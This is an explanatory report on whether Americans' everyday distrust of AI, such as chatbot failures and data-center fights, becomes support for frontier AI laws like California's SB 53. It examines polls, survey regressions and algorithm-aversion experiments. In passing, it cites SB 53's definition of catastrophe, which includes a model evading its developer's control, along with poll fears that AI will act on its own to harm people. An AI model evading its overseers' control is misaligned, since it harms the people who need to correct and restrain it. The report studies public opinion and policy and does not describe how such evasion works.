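# Does everyday distrust of AI become support for frontier AI regulation?

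## What it would mean for everyday distrust to spill over into frontier AI regulation

Many Americans distrust artificial intelligence (AI), and large majorities tell pollsters that they want rules for it. After the November 2026 elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. Some advocates of laws against AI catastrophe think that people who resent the AI in their daily lives may come to support strict rules for the most powerful systems. Others who also fear catastrophe expect the resentment to go into other causes instead.

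In an invented example, a woman in Pennsylvania spends an evening trying to get a refund from an airline's customer-service chatbot, which misreads her three times and never passes her to a person. A month later she learns that a developer plans to build a data center, a warehouse of the kind of computers that run AI, near her children's school. She now says she hates AI. When a pollster asks whether she supports a bill that would make the largest AI companies publish plans for preventing disasters that kill dozens of people, she says yes. The poll counts her as a supporter of the bill, but its headline percentage can't show whether she would have said yes without the chatbot and the data center.

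### What each kind of law makes a company do

Her grievances are an example of everyday AI distrust, which comes from AI uses and effects that people encounter or hear about in ordinary life, such as chatbots, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), automated decisions, job loss and data centers. The bill concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers usually identify these models by the computing power or money used to train them, or by the developer's revenue. A frontier law puts safety duties on the developers of these models because of catastrophic risk, the risk that an AI system will cause or enable mass casualties, very large damage or a loss of human control.

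California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is an example of frontier AI regulation. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

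A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, though it decides much of what the framework contains. It must also summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois also have frontier laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

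A consumer AI law addresses an everyday use or harm. Two weeks after SB 53, California enacted SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, meaning bots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) requires operators to disclose that the bot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and to keep a protocol for conversations about suicide that refers users to a crisis line. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

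Neither law addresses the complaints of the woman in Pennsylvania. SB 243 expressly excludes bots used only for customer service, and SB 53 has no bearing on refunds or building permits. The data center she objects to falls under separate rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Governor Josh Shapiro's restrictions in Pennsylvania as covering energy affordability, community engagement and environmental protection, and as giving municipalities more say over what gets built. She therefore doesn't need a frontier law to get what she wants from government, and one could pass without resolving either of her complaints. If her grievances lead her to support one, it must be because they affect what she thinks of AI in general, or of the companies that make it.

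### The spillover argument

Spillover means that everyday AI distrust causes support for frontier laws that would not otherwise exist. The argument that it happens, and that it matters politically, needs five premises:

1. Distrust of everyday AI is widespread.
2. It generalizes: people who distrust one AI system or use come to distrust AI, or AI companies, as a whole.
3. This general distrust produces support for frontier laws.
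4. The support is firm and salient enough to move politicians.
5. The resulting pressure reaches frontier laws and not only other AI laws.

Firmness is how well a stated opinion survives changes of wording, counterarguments and time. Salience is how much an issue affects what people think about, how they vote and what they do. An opinion can have one without the other. For example, the woman may still answer yes however the question is worded, yet never think about the issue again.

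Campaigners make a version of this argument. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that present economic and social worries may be the "gateway" through which existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something close to it, gets onto the agenda. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First tells the magazine that jobs, surveillance, children and data centers are symptoms, and that the disease is a set of investors and executives who answer to nobody. This is a political version of premise 2, in which people distrust companies rather than machines. The same article reports that existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic. That ranking explains why campaigners want to start with other worries, but it isn't evidence that those worries lead people to care about existential risk. The plan also relies on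 organizers to connect the two issues for people, so its success would not show that distrust spills over unaided.

Premise 2 is already disputed for data centers, the grievance with the most organized opposition. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats land-use fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effects on jobs and daily life. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI and has spent much of his time correcting claims about data centers' water and energy use, thinks the backlash is mostly about data centers. He cites a poll by the news site Heatmap in which opponents could write in their reasons, and very few named anything close to a fear of advanced AI. Spotlight PA (2026) counts more than 800 groups in 49 states opposing about 1,500 planned data centers, and describes distinct fights that can be mistaken for one movement.

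Written reasons are good evidence of what people can put into words, but they may miss a general dislike of AI that made the local complaint easy to believe. Masley himself remarks that people accept false rumors about AI partly because they already see it as a villain. The wider anxiety that Brookings describes is still about jobs and daily life. If Brookings is right, premise 2 gains support, but premise 3 still has to be shown.

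One difficulty for premise 3 is that the airline's chatbot gave the woman evidence that AI is stupid, whereas a bill on catastrophic risk supposes that AI is, or soon will be, very capable. Masley worries that hostility to data centers feeds a belief that AI is fake and useless, and that people who believe this stop considering what powerful systems might do. General distrust of AI could then lead people to oppose a frontier law as a waste of effort on science fiction. Distrust of companies avoids this difficulty, since people can want a reckless firm supervised whatever they think of its product. So it matters a good deal whether the woman comes to distrust AI in general or the companies.

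The last two premises are about politics. Their best-known test is California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that passed the legislature in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) records. The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts premise 5 most sharply, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argues that general support for AI regulation does not come mainly from arguments about catastrophe, and that politicians can satisfy people who want regulation with plenty of measures that do little about catastrophic risks.

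### The rival argument

The opposing case accepts that everyday distrust is widespread and draws the reverse conclusion:

1. Public attention to AI, and legislative time for it, are limited.
2. Everyday harms are more vivid than a catastrophe that has not happened.
3. Everyday harms therefore absorb most of the attention and the time.
4. Frontier laws end up with less of both than they would have had otherwise.

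Crowding out occurs when concern about one harm lowers concern about, or attention to, another, and substitution occurs when a legislature passes a consumer AI law instead of a frontier AI law.

Masley suggests that once a politician has passed or even just advocated a data-center moratorium, voters may feel that somebody has done something about AI. A later proposal to regulate frontier models can then look like an unnecessary second AI bill. He also fears that voters will see the moratorium as the tough position and model regulation as the industry-friendly one. He says he is unsure of all this.

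*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a protest about extinction risk with a petition against a data center. The protest, held in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people and was the largest ever held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. In the same period, a small-town petition in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center project. Signing a petition takes less effort than attending a march, and the petitioners had a single building they could block, so the difference in numbers is larger than the difference in concern. The comparison still shows that it is easier to get people to act against a local data center than on extinction risk.

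In late September 2026, amid warnings of a threat to humanity, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) judged that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a fairly toothless measure on AI's electricity costs for consumers. That fits the rival argument. It would also fit a Congress that could agree on electricity but nothing harder, in which case a frontier bill would have stalled with or without the electricity measure. The rival argument and the spillover argument are both claims about what would have happened otherwise, so they need the same kind of proof. After the elections, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gave the best odds of passage to children's online safety and export controls on chips. Chip exports are not an everyday grievance, which suggests that agreement between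 the parties matters at least as much as how vivid an issue is.

The argument's first premise is probably its weakest, because attention to AI may grow. A person who comes to a meeting about a data center may stay to hear about the models it will run. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites climate campaigning as a precedent, where tying traffic pollution to long-term warming helped make the larger problem tangible. But the climate movement had a common goal of slowing warming, and the article finds little cohesion among striking screenwriters, neighbors of a data center and researchers who write about superhuman AI.

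### What else could produce the same answer in a poll

If a survey finds that people who distrust everyday AI are more likely to support frontier laws, spillover could be the reason, but so could other things. The most direct test is an experiment in which a researcher shows a random half of the respondents an account of a chatbot failure or a data-center dispute, shows the rest something neutral, and then asks everyone about a frontier bill. If support is higher among those shown the account, everyday distrust caused the difference, at least for the length of the survey.

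Alternatively, a third factor may produce both attitudes. The woman may have distrusted large companies since long before chatbots, and that distrust could explain both her dislike of the airline's bot and her support for supervising AI developers. Survey results differ on how much such trust matters. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found less support for slowing or banning advanced AI among people who trusted AI companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. The difference in questions could explain the conflict, since a ban on advanced AI is a stronger measure than regulation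 in general. Both studies found that people who see AI as risky want more regulation, but these findings are correlations and don't show what caused what.

The usual remedy, comparing people who trust AI companies equally, can mislead here. If the chatbot made the woman distrust AI companies, that distrust is a step in the spillover, and holding it constant would remove the effect the researcher is looking for. It is better to compare people who share attitudes that AI cannot have shaped, such as trust in drug or oil companies, or trust in business that a survey recorded some years ago. If everyday distrust no longer predicts support for frontier laws in that comparison, a common cause is the better explanation.

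Direct concern is fear of AI catastrophe that comes from sources such as experts' warnings or news of an accident rather than from everyday experience. If it drives support for frontier regulation, people with no everyday grievance should support regulation as strongly as others do, and respondents should mention catastrophe when they give reasons in their own words. Support should also rise after an incident with a frontier model but stay flat after a local fight over a data center. Politicians can act on direct concern too, and a frontier bill that starts this way has little to do with everyday experience with chatbots. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that senators of both parties were drafting an AI safety bill in September 2026 largely because a researcher had resigned from the AI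 company Anthropic.

The woman may also have had no opinion of the bill and agreed because it sounded safe. Survey researchers call the tendency to "endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content" acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes this definition from the psychologist Jon Krosnick and gives his estimate of the effect as around 10%. Subtracting ten points from a majority of four in five still leaves a large majority, so acquiescence bias alone cannot explain the polls. A looser form, approval of anything with the word "safety" in it, could explain more.

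Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to rate invented regulatory schemes, and even the less popular designs scored above the midpoint of the scale. They interpret this as broad support for regulation, but people who approve of any proposal would give similar ratings. When respondents had to choose between two schemes, those that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. A habit of saying yes can't explain that preference. To test for this habit when polling on a frontier AI bill, a pollster can reverse the wording, state the costs and the opponents' case, or offer a rival bill alongside. The pollster can also include an invented measure of no value as a control. If it gets as much support as the real bill, the poll has measured politeness rather than support for the bill.

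### Opinion, legislature and election

The spillover argument can be right about individuals while the crowding-out argument is right about legislatures. The woman's bad month may leave her more worried about every kind of AI, while her state legislature may spend its session on data centers and adjourn before it reaches a frontier bill.

Legislatures also fight over existing laws. Preemption is a federal law or action that overrides state laws on the same subject. Parents who defend a chatbot law against preemption also protect SB 53 if they defeat the whole proposal, but if they win only an exception for children's safety laws, known as a carve-out, SB 53 may still be overridden.

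Everyday distrust can also lead to frontier regulation through elections, even when voters have no opinion about frontier laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, who centered his campaign on opposition to local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development. Someone who voted for him because of a data center, and who has never thought about frontier AI, has helped elect a likely supporter of a frontier law. A survey of the district would not detect this effect, so the evidence would have to come from Lawrence's votes in Congress.

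## What people distrust about AI and which rules they want

In a mid-October 2026 poll of 2,545 American adults by ABC, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Two-thirds said the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate it. According to the spillover argument, the belief that AI is bad for society helps explain the desire for more regulation. But the two majorities could consist largely of different people, or of the same people answering for unrelated reasons.

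### Everyday and catastrophic fears side by side

Three other national polls from the summer and autumn of 2026 also asked about particular fears. The Associated Press ran one with NORC, a research organization. CBS News ran another, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), with the pollster YouGov. The third is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center.

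| Poll and dates (2026) | Adults | What respondents judged | Everyday fears | Catastrophic fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, October 9–13 | 2,545 | Whether the growth of AI brings a "high risk" of each outcome | Loss of many jobs 65%; people losing the ability to decide without AI 62%; more inequality 54% | Human extinction 33% |
| Associated Press, September 24–28 | 2,140 | Whether each goal is extremely or very important for the government | Protecting workers, about 8 in 10 | Keeping AI under human control, about 8 in 10 |
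| CBS News, September 16–18 | 2,051 | Whether they worry about each outcome | Wide concern about job losses | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | Whether AI's impact over ten years will be negative | Privacy 69%; children's safety online 61%; jobs 58%; accuracy of online news 51% | Not asked |

The everyday fears are widespread enough to support the first premise of the spillover argument, but they are selective. In the spring, 57% of the Annenberg center's respondents expected AI to be good for medical research. Half of ABC's respondents said AI was good for them personally, and CBS found very few people who wanted to stop AI altogether. Most wanted to slow it down but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China.

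The most common fear in ABC's poll was AI hacking secure computer systems, which 73% saw as a high risk. That could mean a drained bank account or an attack on a power grid, but SB 53 deals only with hacking on the larger scale. Someone who fears a large attack has a reason to want a frontier law, and that reason has little to do with chatbots or extinction.

Extinction came last in ABC's list, but control over AI tied for first in the Associated Press poll. ABC asked how large each risk is, while the Associated Press asked how much the government should care about each item. People can want protection against something they don't expect to happen. Only about half of the Associated Press respondents gave the same importance to promoting technological innovation, so they weren't simply approving of everything on the list. Still, people who want "human control" may not be thinking of a catastrophe.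 The woman in Pennsylvania who spent an evening with the airline's chatbot, for example, might want a human in control of refunds.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed, has both an everyday grievance about AI and a catastrophic fear of it. His main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He traces the catastrophic fear to *The Terminator*, a film in which robots kill nearly everyone, and remarks that "people relate to that." A poll would record both fears but not where the second came from, so it could look as if the first had led to it.

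People also distrust AI companies. In CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), a May survey of 2,064 adults, large majorities thought AI companies promote AI to gain power for themselves and to replace human workers. In September, CBS found that people tended not to expect the companies to manage AI responsibly on their own.

Many voters still see a role for the companies in regulating AI. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, and 54% gave the tech industry a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, while 51% gave the federal government that much. SB 53 divides the work in a similar way by having developers write their own safety frameworks. A voter who deeply distrusts the companies might reasonably find that arrangement too weak.

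### How much of the demand for rules depends on pessimism

The third premise is that general distrust produces support for frontier laws. A first step in testing it is to check whether people who think worse of AI want more regulation of any kind. The best published figures come from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20. Asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% chose "too little." The question offered three answers rather than a statement to agree with, so a tendency to agree can't have produced that figure.

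The share who said the government had done too little varied with the impact people expected AI to have on the country over the next ten years. It was 83% among those who expected a very negative impact, 57% among those who expected equal amounts of good and bad, and 43% among those who expected a very positive impact.

Even if outlook caused the entire difference and every respondent became as hopeful as the most hopeful group, 43% would still say that the government had done too little. Outlook therefore accounts for at most 22 of the 65 points, or about a third.

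The effect would be smaller if everyone expected equal amounts of good and bad, with the share falling by 8 points, to 57%. If only the very pessimistic 22% of the sample moved to that view, the share would fall by about 6 points.

Only 7% of respondents, around 90 people, expected a very positive impact, so the 43% could easily be off by ten points or more. Outlook also differs from everyday distrust, and some of the 22 points may come from people who are pessimistic because they fear a catastrophe.

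Conversely, people can be hopeful about AI overall and still resent a particular use of it. In the center's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, but 69% expected it to harm privacy. If such worries lead hopeful people to want rules, part of the remaining 43% also comes from everyday distrust.

A larger limit is that the question is about regulating AI in general. One respondent may have been thinking of deepfakes, another of hiring software and a third of models that could help build a weapon. The 65% therefore doesn't measure support for a law like SB 53, and the 22 points don't measure how much of that support comes from distrust.

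Differences between users and non-users also suggest that distrust of AI and demand for rules are only loosely connected. In the summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact, 25 points more than among heavy users. Yet 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of only 8 points.

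In some surveys, the age groups that distrust AI more are less likely to want regulation. In the spring, 47% of people aged 30 to 49 expected a negative impact, compared with 32% of those 65 and over, but the older group was more likely to say the government had done too little (73% to 57%). ABC found that people under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society, while Fox News found that they were less likely than the oldest voters to call regulation urgent (69% to 84%). This pattern isn't entirely consistent, since the youngest adults in the Annenberg center's summer survey were the most likely of any age group to say "too little," at 74%. But if distrust were the main reason people want rules, the most distrustful age groups should want them most in every survey.

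### Whether party explains the link

Party loyalty could cause both distrust of AI and support for regulating it. This is useful to test because most people formed their loyalties before chatbots existed. Democrats may dislike a technology they associate with Donald Trump's allies and also favor regulating most industries. In the spring survey, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact. The gap was much wider on regulation, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying there was "too little."

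Even so, party can't explain the whole 40-point gap between pessimists and optimists. The parties differ by 24 points, so party alone could produce a gap that large only if every very pessimistic respondent were a Democrat and every very hopeful one a Republican. Its true contribution must be well below 24 points, because 24% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans were very pessimistic. Other common causes, such as a long-standing distrust of big business, could still explain the rest.

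Party also affects what the answer "too little" means, since the answer partly reflects people's opinion of the government in power. In ABC's October poll, 92% of Democrats disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. Some of the people who most want regulation therefore have little faith in the regulator, which could matter when a bill gives a federal agency new powers.

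### Opposition to data centers rose while the demand for regulation barely moved

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in the spring and summer of 2026. Over those four months, opposition to new data centers in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. Because the same people also answered questions about AI as a whole, the survey is close to a natural experiment on whether a specific, fast-growing grievance spreads to people's views of AI in general.

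Their views of AI as a whole hardly changed. The share expecting a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%, and the share saying the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%. Both changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Hostility to data centers seems to have grown without making people gloomier about AI, as one would expect if Masley is right that the backlash is mostly about data centers.

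The result doesn't rule out a moderate spillover. Among people interviewed twice, opposition to data centers rose by 12.5 points and demand for regulation by 3.4, but the margin of error for the second figure ranges from a slight fall to a rise of 7.1 points. At the top of that range, the rise in demand for regulation would be more than half the rise in opposition to data centers. Four months may also be too short for a spillover to appear, if people need time, or a campaigner, to connect a data center with the companies that will use it. Since two-thirds already wanted more regulation in the spring, many of the new opponents of data centers may have been among them.

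Direct concern didn't grow much over the year either. Reuters/Ipsos found that 62% of Americans feared for humankind's future in October 2026, about the same share as in August 2025. There had been a year of AI incidents between the two polls, and the Associated Press noted that by September 2026 even the leaders of companies developing frontier AI were calling for a slowdown. If fear of catastrophe responded readily to such news, it should have risen. Perhaps most people who were open to the fear already had it, or the incidents meant little to people who don't follow the industry.

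That 62% is nearly double the share who told ABC in the same month that extinction was a high risk. Fearing for humankind's future is broader than rating extinction as a high risk, and can include fears of mass unemployment or of a society that can no longer think for itself. People can therefore cite the first figure to argue that the public fears catastrophe, or the second to argue that it doesn't.

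Fear of extinction can explain only part of the support for regulation in ABC's own figures. A third of respondents rated extinction as a high risk, and two-thirds wanted more federal regulation. Even if everyone who saw a high risk wanted more regulation, they would make up only about half of those who did. Among Republicans, 24% saw a high risk and 54% wanted more regulation, so more than half of the Republicans who wanted more regulation did not see a high risk. Some of the people without that fear may still think extinction is worth guarding against. Most of them probably have jobs, children, hacking or something else in mind, and a consumer AI law could satisfy many of them.

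### Perceived risk and trust in seven countries

A regression can partly separate influences that occur together, such as age and education, which percentages by group can't do. It estimates how much one answer varies with another among people who are similar in the other respects the survey recorded.

Lundgren and Tallberg recruited at least 2,000 adults in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States through the online panels of the company Dynata. They asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation," on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States. Their regression allows for differences between countries and gives these estimates:

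| Groups compared | Difference in support, in scale points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| See AI as a risk vs. see it as an opportunity | +0.634 | 0.074 |
| Neutral on risk vs. see AI as an opportunity | −0.212 | 0.071 |
| High vs. low trust in technology firms | +0.133 | 0.080 |
| High vs. low trust in government | +0.123 | 0.079 |
| High vs. low knowledge of AI | +0.257 | 0.047 |
| Left vs. center | +0.088 | 0.058 |
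| Right vs. center | −0.044 | 0.068 |
| High vs. low education | +0.661 | 0.073 |
| High vs. low income | +0.623 | 0.068 |
| Aged 65 and over vs. 18–34 | +0.601 | 0.079 |
| Manual workers vs. people outside the labor force | −0.085 | 0.086 |

Researchers usually treat an estimate as distinct from chance when it is at least about twice its standard error. The estimated effect of perceived risk on support for regulation is well above that threshold, and it is about as large as the effect of education, income or old age. All the factors in the model together account for 15% of the variation in support, so most of the differences between people come from factors outside the model. Lundgren and Tallberg did not register this analysis in advance, so it is more tentative than their main experiment.

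The link with risk loosely supports the third premise, because people who think AI is dangerous do want more regulation. But the question was whether AI is a risk or an opportunity "to human society," which covers both job losses and loss of control.

Support for regulation also doesn't rise steadily with perceived risk. People who were neutral about AI wanted regulation less than people who saw it as an opportunity. Support may depend on having a definite view of AI, as well as on having a negative one. A simpler explanation is that inattentive respondents pick the midpoint of every scale. About four in ten people in this survey failed a demanding attention check.

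The version of spillover in which people come to distrust companies predicts less support for regulation among people who trust technology firms. The estimate has the opposite sign, but it is not statistically significant. In a second model, which only looks at whether a person scored 5 or higher, the estimate is 0.262 with a standard error of 0.116, which is statistically significant. So if trust in firms makes a difference here, people who trust them want slightly more regulation.

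This may understate the effect of distrust, because comparing people who perceive equal risk leaves out any effect distrust has by changing how much risk people perceive. The outcome is also general, so someone who trusts the large AI companies can agree that "AI requires regulation," perhaps with other developers in mind, and still oppose a law that binds the companies they trust.

Among possible common causes, neither political ideology nor trust in government was clearly related to support for regulation. The American party gap in the Annenberg survey therefore probably has more to do with the current government than with left and right in general. Occupation made no clear difference either. If fear of losing one's job were a strong source of support, some occupations might stand out, although occupation is a poor substitute for asking people whether they feel threatened.

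The part of the study that Lundgren and Tallberg planned in advance is closer to everyday experience. Respondents chose between invented regulatory schemes for AI at work, in policing and in war. People who expected AI to affect them badly in one of these areas more strongly preferred schemes for that area that put safety before innovation.

On average, putting safety first raised a scheme's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points at work and in policing, and by about 14 in war. People gave safety nearly the same priority whether the AI was managing staff or guiding weapons. This pattern would appear if people generalized their views from one use of AI to another, but also if they were cautious by temperament, regardless of AI.

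Respondents preferred governments to technology firms for writing the rules on AI in policing and war. They had no clear preference for AI at work, the use that most people are likely to encounter themselves. This weakens the case that workplace grievances will become a demand for government supervision of frontier developers.

### Misinformation, loss of control and the German survey

A different kind of analysis shows how much the results depend on what a pollster asks. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. They fitted a Bayesian network, a map in which an arrow joins two survey answers if knowing one helps to predict the other even after accounting for the rest of the map. The method can show where one attitude relates to another only through a third. The arrows come from correlations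 and from some ordering rules that the researchers imposed, so they don't establish causes.

In the survey, 90% of respondents said there should be legal requirements for AI. The best predictor of this answer was a person's opinion of the European Union's planned AI rules, which accounted for 33% of the variation. Voting intention accounted for 13% and recent exposure to AI in the media for 12%. Fear that AI will become uncontrollable and the belief that it will spread misinformation each accounted for less than 1%.

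The same fear of losing control accounted for 88% of the variation in whether people thought the EU rules were strict enough, although the previous two figures, taken alone, suggest that neither direct concern nor everyday distrust matters. Among people who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% called the rules too weak, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

Among Germans, the everyday worry that AI will spread misinformation is also clearly linked to a close to catastrophic one, that AI will become uncontrollable. Of those who strongly agreed that AI will spread misinformation, 56% also strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 19% of those who strongly disagreed.

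Multiplying together the probabilities published by Cremaschi and colleagues suggests that about 36% of people who are most worried about misinformation would call the EU rules too weak, compared with 24% of those who are least worried. But roughly 90% of the most worried and 89% of the least worried would say that legal requirements should exist. This everyday worry is associated with views on how strict the rules should be much more than with views on whether there should be any.

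Almost everyone already agrees that AI needs some rules, so polls that ask whether AI should be regulated can show little effect of distrust. Questions about how strict the rules should be are a better way to look for spillover. The seven-country survey may have had the same problem, since average agreement was well above the middle of the scale in every country.

On the map, the arrow runs from fear of losing control of AI to worry about misinformation, so the chain doesn't show that worry about misinformation spreads to fear of catastrophe. We can't tell from the data alone which way the influence goes, and both worries could have a common cause. People who doubted that AI would make life easier were much more likely to fear losing control of it, so a general dislike of new technology could explain all of these answers.

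Opinions of the EU rules may also rest on little knowledge. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the rules, yet just 8% answered "don't know" when asked to judge them. Many people must have relied on what the interviewer told them or on their general feeling about AI. If so, the answer "not strict enough" may reflect fear of AI more than a view of the law.

### The closest thing to a direct test

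Testing the third premise properly would require a survey that measures distrust of everyday AI and support for a specific frontier law in the same people. No published national survey appears to do this for a law like SB 53. The closest is the 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults that Bullock and colleagues analyzed, which included questions about everyday systems and about rules much more drastic than SB 53.

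Respondents rated their trust in everyday AI: chatbots, large language models (the systems behind most current chatbots), robots and game-playing AI. They also rated their support for three proposals on frontier AI: a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centers large enough to train such AI, and a global ban on developing sentient AI. Average support for the three was 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, somewhat above the midpoint.

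People who trusted everyday AI less supported the bans more. The correlation was −0.38, a moderate link on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one. The link persisted when Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar demographics, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in government and AI companies. In that comparison, people one standard deviation (the typical distance of an answer from the average) lower in trust in AI technology were on average 0.39 standard deviations higher in support for the bans.

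The equivalent figure for trust in AI companies was only 0.11. That is surprising if people distrust chatbots because they find them stupid, but perhaps most find them unsettling instead. Respondents reported only whether they trust these systems, so the survey can't distinguish these two kinds of distrust.

When the researchers also accounted for how risky people thought AI was, the figure for trust in AI technology fell from 0.39 to 0.16, and trust in companies was no longer significantly linked to support for the bans. Perceived risk had by far the strongest link, at 0.59. Spillover could explain the drop in the trust figure, if distrust of chatbots makes people think AI is dangerous and therefore support a ban, but so could direct concern, if people fear AI for other reasons and distrust chatbots as a result.

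The survey results don't show which of these readings is right, because the measure of risk averages fear of extinction with fear of harm to oneself, to other Americans and to future generations. People who scored high on one tended to score high on the others. Separate results for the extinction question would help. If distrust of chatbots still predicted support for the bans among people who were equally worried about extinction, direct concern would be a weaker explanation.

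The same data suggest that a general distrust of institutions does not explain everything. Once Bullock and colleagues had controlled for trust in AI and in AI companies, people who trusted the government more were more supportive of the bans. But people who trusted the government also tended to trust AI and the companies that make it, which went with less support for the bans. These effects cancelled out, so trust in government by itself had almost no correlation with support. Someone who distrusts every large institution has a reason to want frontier developers restrained, but also a reason to doubt that the government should do it. Pessimism about AI and pessimism about government policy do occur together. In May 2026, CBS News found that people who doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate uses of AI were especially likely to expect job losses from it.

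A ban on superhuman AI is also very different from SB 53, which forbids no model. A person might support only one of them because they consider SB 53 paperwork or a ban reckless. A better survey would ask about an actual frontier law and about trust in other industries, to check whether a broader distrust of industry explains both distrust of AI and support for regulating it.

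## Whether a failure by one AI system lowers trust in all of them

Bullock and colleagues found in a survey that Americans who distrust everyday AI are more likely to support bans on superhuman AI. Experiments can show whether a bad experience with one system changes what people think of the others, but the survey can't, because people who already dislike AI may notice its failures more.

After her evening with the airline's chatbot, the woman in Pennsylvania might come to distrust that chatbot, other AI systems, the companies behind them, or the officials who ought to supervise them. Research on algorithm aversion, including Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), covers only distrust of the product itself. After seeing mistakes, people stop relying on an algorithm faster than on a human adviser. That would give her a reason to phone the airline next time, but not to support frontier AI regulation.

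### Mistakes by government algorithms

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested whether one algorithm's failure counts against a different algorithm. They ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants in total and registered their plans in advance. In one, participants read a news story based on a real case in Arkansas, where a woman with cerebral palsy had her home care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would get it wrong. The other experiments varied the setting:

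| Participants | What they rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely) | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | Errors in another state's disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 adults matched to the US population | Errors in another state's Social Security benefits | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 202 people in computing and technology | Errors in their own state's fraud checks | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
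| 502 online workers | Errors in another state's unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| 201 parents | Errors in their own state's aid to families | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| 200 adults | Errors in another police department's work on child abuse | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

By convention, a gap of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. People who work in technology showed about the same gap as the general public, so ignorance of AI is not a good explanation for it.

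Longoni and colleagues think the cause is that people see algorithms as much more alike than humans are. To test this, they told some participants that different contractors train each state's algorithms, so the algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the expected likelihood of another algorithm failing from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person.

These experiments compare an algorithm's failure with a person's failure rather than with no failure, so some of the gap could come from a low opinion of algorithms that participants already had. The contractor experiment makes it less likely that this explains the whole gap, because a fixed low opinion should have persisted despite the extra information. But that information came close to telling participants not to generalize, so the experiment doesn't show how readily they would distinguish between systems on their own.

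The gap was also larger among people uncomfortable with new technology, and it disappeared among those fairly comfortable with it. If failures mostly confirm the views of people who were already uneasy, they create less new distrust than the averages suggest.

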